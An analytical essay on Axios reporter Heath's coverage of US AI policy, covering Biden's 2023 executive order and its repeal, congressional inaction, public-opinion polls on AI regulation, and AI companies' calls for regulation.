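Maria Curi and Ashley Gold wrote the first report on the order in Axios AI+ on 30 October 2023, the day Biden signed it. Heath's analysis followed on 1 November, and the newsletter credits it to him. Axios' *What's in Biden's AI executive order* (2023) is a slightly longer version.

Heath called the order "more carrot than stick" and identified testing as its strictest part. Developers of models that could threaten national security, the economy or public health would have to report to the government before and after release. The National Institute of Standards and Technology would write standards for red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its flaws. The government would make developers share the results under the Defense Production Act, which gives the president powers over industry for national defence.

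The order's threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations was ten times the one the EU chose five weeks later. Heath was right that hardly any existing service would reach it, but his description made the order sound weaker than it was. CSET added that officials expected the next generation of models to reach the threshold, and that the order set a lower one for models that work with biological data.

Heath's reporting was strongest on what the order left out. It did not require licences for the most advanced models, which Sam Altman of OpenAI had supported, or ban the riskiest uses. Developers did not have to disclose their training data or the size of their models, and courts would have to work out how copyright applied. Heath also found the testing rules unclear about what the government could do if it disliked a company's results. Henshall (2023) reported similar doubts among experts in a TIME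 article published the same day, *Why Biden's AI Executive Order Only Goes So Far*.

In a companion story, Sam Sabin reported an objection that Heath's analysis lacks. Brian Chen of the research institute Data & Society told Axios that enthusiasm for red-teaming was pushing aside other checks, such as assessments of how an algorithm affects people. Testers can find out whether a model gives dangerous instructions, but they are less likely to notice that a hiring system treats applicants unfairly.

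### The repeal and Congress

Heath warned that a later president could reverse the order, which made it less stable than a law. He also suggested that opponents might challenge it in court. According to Glover, in *What You Need to Know About the Biden-Harris Executive Order on AI*, President Trump revoked it in January 2025 and issued a replacement about removing barriers to American leadership in AI. The original order had lasted less than 15 months.

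The repeal also bears out Heath's warning, in his story on the EU deal, that the long wait before the rules applied gave the United States or others room to undercut them with looser ones. The United States dropped its testing rules just before the first European bans took effect, and the EU later postponed its high-risk rules partly to become more competitive. Heath's earlier suggestion that Biden's order might put the United States ahead in the race to regulate AI held true only briefly.

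Heath predicted that unless "a fractious Congress" could unite, the order was "likely to be the only AI law of the land" for a long time. He was right about Congress, which had still not passed a broad AI law by early December 2026. But the order did not last long, as his own warning about reversal should have suggested. He also said Congress might agree on a narrow problem, such as AI in elections. In 2025 it agreed on a different one and passed the Take It Down Act, which covers intimate images published without consent, including those made with AI.

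Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, was more hopeful, predicting in an interview with Axios (2023) that Congress would pass AI legislation by 2025. Heath thought in December 2023 that a loose coalition of banks, unions, charities and investors working on practical safeguards might reduce the pressure on Congress to act. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that Congress was by then under plenty of pressure, but lawmakers could not agree and Trump opposed regulation. According to News From The States' *'Dumbfounds us all'* (2026), published later that September, the only measure with a plausible chance of passing before the midterm elections was a weak one on electricity costs.

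Heath's forecast also left out the states, whose AI laws have since become central to the argument in Washington. In December 2025 Trump signed an order to establish a national policy framework. Mondaq's *Winter AI wrap* describes the order as an attack on new state legislation. In June 2026 House members from both parties proposed a federal framework that would override state AI laws for three years (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). After the Democrats won the midterms, Athena Smith (2026) wrote in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* that a federal standard was possible, but expected the patchwork of state laws to survive.

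## Polls, interviews and analysis of the AI debate

Public opinion was one of Heath's reasons for expecting little from Congress. In an autumn 2023 survey, Americans ranked AI regulation eleventh among 15 priorities. Axios' *Poll* (2023) suggested that lawmakers might therefore put off decisions until after the 2024 election. Three months earlier, Axios had reported that majorities in both parties supported federal regulation. The two results are compatible, since people can want a law without considering it urgent, but a politician who saw only one could easily misjudge voters.

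### Heath's part in the polls

Heath reported the Axios–Morning Consult poll on elections, which Axios (2023) credits to him in its 11 September newsletter. In the 8 November issue, Axios (2023) names him and Margaret Talev as the reporters of a survey of computer science professors. The Benton Institute lists the story about Americans' priorities under his name.

Heath probably wrote Axios' *Exclusive poll*, which covers the AI Policy Institute poll. The archived copy has no byline, but he discussed the results on the company's podcast, in Axios' *How AI giants are losing Americans’ trust* (2023). He also opened the issue of 5 March 2024, which included Edelman data on trust in AI companies, but Axios (2024) credits that item to Ina Fried.

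| Poll | Date | Sample | Heath's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute, run by YouGov | 18–21 July 2023 | 1,001 voters | Discussed it on a podcast; probably wrote the story |
| Axios–Morning Consult, on elections | 10–13 August 2023 | 2,203 adults | Reported it |
| Axios–Morning Consult, on priorities | 27–29 October 2023 | 2,203 adults | Story listed under his name |
| Axios–Generation Lab–Syracuse University | Published 8 November 2023 | 216 computer science professors | Reported it with Talev |
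| Edelman, on trust | Published 5 March 2024 | Not given in the story | None; Fried reported it |

### The AI Policy Institute poll and the trouble with exclusives

In the July 2023 poll, 82% of voters said they did not trust technology executives to regulate AI. Voters supported a federal agency to regulate it by 56% to 14%, and 72% wanted to slow AI development, while 8% wanted to speed it up. Three in four Democrats, and the same share of Republicans, thought AI could eventually threaten humanity's existence.

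The poll's sponsor had a stake in the results. The AI Policy Institute used the poll to launch itself, and said in its press release, *Poll Shows Overwhelming Concern About Risks From AI as New Institute Launches*, that it aimed "to both gauge and shape public opinion" and to press lawmakers to act. Axios introduced the institute as an "AI-focused think tank" and mentioned only in the last paragraph that it favoured caution. On the podcast, the host referred to "a recent YouGov poll" and did not mention the institute. YouGov ran the survey, but listeners would not have known that a campaigning group had commissioned it.

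Because the story was an exclusive, the institute could also choose which results came out first. It withheld voters' views on particular policies until Friday 11 August, so Axios' readers saw voters' general alarm about AI before their views on the proposals. Axios reported that 86% of voters thought AI could accidentally cause a catastrophe, but did not mention that the release mistakenly gives two figures for this, 83% and 86%.

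There is still a good case for running the story. The institute published its full results, with breakdowns by group, so anyone could check them. Axios added material that the sponsor had no reason to supply, including a KPMG study in which only 49% of Americans had confidence in their government's ability to regulate AI. Gallup, an independent pollster, soon found much the same distrust. Four in five American adults did not trust businesses to use AI responsibly, according to Tech Brew's *Americans side-eye AI in new Gallup poll* (2023). Gallup asked a different question, but the sponsor clearly did not invent the 82%.

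On the podcast, Heath said people were telling pollsters that they trusted the government more than technology companies, but the institute's published findings contain no such comparison. A voter can reject self-regulation and want an agency, yet still expect the agency to do a poor job, and the KPMG figure suggests many would expect that. The written story also called the poll an example of "slowly eroding trust in tech companies", although a single survey can't show a trend.

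Edelman, a communications firm, also gave Axios early access to data showing that trust in AI companies had fallen over five years from 61% to 53% worldwide and from 50% to 35% in the United States. Axios' *Public trust in AI is sinking across the board* then quoted an Edelman executive on how companies could win trust back, a service that a communications firm can sell.

In January 2024, an uncredited item in an issue that Heath opened from Davos reported on a Deloitte survey of 2,800 executives (Axios, 2024). Only one in five thought their organisation was well prepared for the skills AI would require. Deloitte's chief executive said in an exclusive interview that no organisation could have all the expertise it needed "within its own four walls". The item doesn't mention that Deloitte sells outside expertise.

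### Wanting regulation and ranking it

In Axios' election poll, 53% of adults expected misinformation spread by AI to affect who won the presidency in 2024. Only 26% said a new federal agency was the best option for regulating AI, and one in three said nobody could regulate it effectively. A month earlier, 56% of the voters in the AI Policy Institute's poll had supported an agency.

Americans had probably not changed their minds in a month. People more readily support an agency when the only other choice is to oppose it than when they have to pick it from a list. One poll also surveyed voters, while the other surveyed all adults. A lawmaker wondering whether an agency would be popular could have cited either number.

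In the October survey, avoiding a government shutdown ranked first among priorities. Regulating AI was a top priority for 27% of adults and "important, but a lower priority" for another 33%. The headline's claim that AI regulation "is not a priority" is a little strong, since 60% called it important, but it did rank low. The AI Policy Institute had conceded in its own press release that AI was less salient than other political topics, which Axios' story on the institute's poll left out.

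Heath explained the problem clearly in a longer radio interview, Marketplace's *How do Americans feel about AI?* (2023), the week after the podcast. He said it was "easy to support a regulation in theory" and that people might like it less once they saw a draft. He expected the parties to "discover their differences again". This is a better guide to the polls than anything in the written stories. He also said that men and women differed by only single digits in how they related to the technology, but by October, 44% of women and 23% of men told Morning Consult that it wasn't possible to regulate AI.

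### What later polls found

Americans' distrust of AI has persisted. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) found that 39% of Americans thought AI did more harm than good, nearly the same as the 40% in 2023, after opinion had softened for two years. Only 27% trusted businesses to use AI responsibly.

The AI Policy Institute also repeated its question about whether people were more concerned or more excited. In *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), its survey of 1,007 likely voters, 56% were more concerned and 18% more excited, compared with 62% and 21% three years earlier. The difference is not good evidence that concern fell, because the institute had switched to other online panels and the two margins of error cover most of the gap.

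The 2026 survey is more useful for showing how wording affects answers. Support for federal oversight ranged from 59% to 78% across eight versions of the question, and was highest when the alternative was no regulation, with users alone responsible for illegal activity. Two other questions described a ban on local data centres in identical terms, but support for the ban was 57% when the alternative was data centres without AI rules and 38% when the alternative included safeguards.

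Heath's prediction about the parties has partly come true. The institute calls partisan differences "negligible", but the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026) reports a wide gap in a university survey of 1,330 adults. Majorities in both parties said the government had done too little to regulate AI, with 77% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans holding that view. Some Republicans may have been defending a Republican president's record.

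In a May 2026 poll of 1,002 registered voters, Fox News (2026) found that 77% thought it extremely or very urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation. But it is hard to tell whether AI has moved up from eleventh place because, unlike Morning Consult, Fox News did not ask voters to weigh AI against health care or the economy.

### Why AI companies asked for regulation

In May 2023 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, called for a new federal agency and licences to operate the most powerful AI tools. Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Calls for a New US Agency and Licensing for AI* (2023) noted that OpenAI had made similar proposals. Biden's order did not require licences, but the requests raised the question of why companies would ask to be regulated.

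Heath and Talev surveyed 216 computer science professors, 56% of whom called AI executives "extremely" or "somewhat" disingenuous in their calls for regulation. When asked to choose one priority for regulation, 34% picked misinformation, 20% national security and only 5% protecting jobs. Still, 72% were optimistic about "where we will land with AI in the end". The story appeared within a week of the Bletchley summit, where Axios had counted Sam Altman among the winners.

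The opening sentence overstates the result. It describes most of the experts as viewing the executives as "dishonest, untrustworthy and disingenuous", but the reported figure concerns only the executives' calls for regulation. The majority is also slim. A random sample of 216 would have a margin of error of nearly seven percentage points, and the newsletter omits how the pollsters chose the professors and how many declined to answer.

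Axios also suggested that many professors believed big companies want regulation because start-ups would struggle to comply. The professors' answers don't establish this, since a professor might equally think the executives disingenuous because they didn't really want regulation and expected Congress to do nothing. The theory is plausible, because a large company can pay for lawyers and tests that a small one can't afford. But licences for only the most powerful models would first affect the companies asking for them, and an executive can believe a warning that is also good for business.

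In an interview with Ashley Gold and Maria Curi for Axios (2024), Jack Clark of Anthropic said regulation was "essential" because a bad accident or misuse would set the industry back decades. This commercial reason for regulation is unrelated to shutting out rivals.

The companies' later conduct is better evidence than the professors' opinions, but it is mixed. By March 2025, when OpenAI's Chris Lehane gave an interview to Axios (2025), the leading companies had moved from "begging for regulation" to asking for policies that would help them grow and beat China. Because this change suited a new administration, it supports the professors' doubts about how committed the companies were to their earlier requests. Yet Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was hardly following the political mood when he proposed in June 2026 that the government should have legal power to block dangerous AI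 deployments. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) described his ideas as far beyond anything under serious consideration in Washington.

Axios expected critics to accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its dominance. Vice President JD Vance and White House adviser David Sacks had by then voiced similar suspicions about AI companies. According to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*, Vance suggested that the companies might want regulation to crush future competitors, and Sacks accused them of "fearmongering" for the same purpose.

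### Davos and the leaders of the AI companies

Heath went to the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2024, but colleagues did the best-known interviews. Fried interviewed Altman (Morrone, 2024), who told her that future products would have to give different answers to users with different values, which would make many people uncomfortable. He was nervous about AI's effect on elections but rejected the idea that a large election team would solve the problem. Mike Allen interviewed Alex Karp, the head of the data company Palantir (Axios, 2024).

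Axios's recap of the event (2024) names Allen, Fried and Heath as the interviewers of Karp, Altman and Eva Maydell, the member of the European Parliament who had been Heath's source on the AI Act. So Heath almost certainly interviewed Maydell. She said many companies were already preparing for regulation, and described "a little bit of uncertainty around some European AI companies" over rules for general-purpose models. This understated a dispute in which three governments had tried to keep binding rules out of the law. The recap prints her answers without the questions, so it doesn't show how hard Heath pressed her.

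He also wrote up Alison Snyder's interview with Lila Ibrahim, Google DeepMind's chief operating officer. Ibrahim said she had become more optimistic because AI developers were working with each other and with governments to manage risks. The item includes no objection and no example of a risk that this cooperation had reduced.

Heath was more demanding a few days later, when he and Scott Rosenberg covered Mark Zuckerberg's announcement that Meta would build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI with human-level reasoning, and release it openly. In the 22 January newsletter by Axios (2024), they pointed out that Meta, Google and OpenAI could not define AGI clearly or say how they would know they had achieved it. They quoted Zuckerberg's admission to the news site The Verge that he had no "one-sentence, pithy definition". They also contrasted his ambition with the views of Meta's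 chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, who had said in Davos that he would be happy to see something as smart as a cat by the end of his career.

Rosenberg and Heath test the claim soundly by asking what would count as success and finding an informed doubter inside Meta. However, they do not address the policy question. If Meta did build such a system and released it openly, nobody could take it back, and they did not ask what safeguards Zuckerberg had in mind.

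None of the known interviews from this period with leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft or Meta is clearly Heath's own. His contribution was to compare the companies' promises with their actions, most fully in an article from the previous month.

### "AI's road to reality"

In "AI's road to reality" (Axios, 2023), Heath argued that banks, charities, unions, investors and the White House were forming a practical coalition, with a position between those who feared losing control of AI and those who wanted to develop it at full speed. Its members were trying to encourage innovation while protecting people from AI's immediate harms.

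Heath supported this with many examples. Charities had committed more than $200 million to AI development in the public interest, and 50 venture capital firms had made voluntary commitments about the start-ups they funded. Large American banks had increased their "responsible AI" staff by 43% between May and September 2023, according to a consultancy. Philips, the Dutch health technology company, was using AI for narrow purposes such as mobile lung cancer screening for firefighters.

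These examples show plenty of activity, but not a coalition. A bank that hires compliance staff and a charity that fights monopolies may want different things. The 43% also means little without the number of staff the banks started with. Heath counted both government testing of powerful models and the spread of open-source models, though many people worried about losing control of AI had campaigned for the testing and consider the spread of open-source models a danger.

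Heath acknowledged weaknesses in the middle road. He wrote that the biggest companies were avoiding it, with Google and the alliance of Microsoft and OpenAI "flooring the pedal" on deployment while making "broad but vague commitments" to caution. Its supporters were not neutral either. Some saw it as a way to limit the power of big technology companies or to rebrand effective altruism, a movement that has worked extensively on AI's long-term risks. Others saw AI safety as a "cash cow".

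A critic could object that the article treats long-term risk as one of two extremes and then sets it aside. Heath justified this by saying that Americans consistently told pollsters they worried more about jobs and daily life than about AI's long-term risks and rewards. The October poll supports him. When Morning Consult asked people to describe their worries in their own words, they most often named jobs, misinformation and privacy.

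But other polls he had covered that year showed more concern. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 70% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In Axios' own August poll, nearly two-thirds of adults thought humans would definitely or probably lose control of AI, and more than half of that group expected it within five years. People seem to take the danger seriously when a pollster raises it, but seldom bring it up themselves. Polls only measure what people worry about, and a risk can be large even if few people think about it.

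Heath had already covered the subject in an Axios (2023) report of 1 August 2023, written with Andrew Freedman and Sam Baker, which described AI as one of three threats to human existence, along with nuclear weapons and climate change. They wrote that AI's leading architects saw a "non-zero chance" that it would destroy humanity. The December article was about how businesses and institutions were adopting AI, so its focus on immediate harms was reasonable. That focus is a weaker answer to people who fear a loss of control, because they mainly fear the most powerful models, and Heath found that the companies building those models had not taken the middle road.
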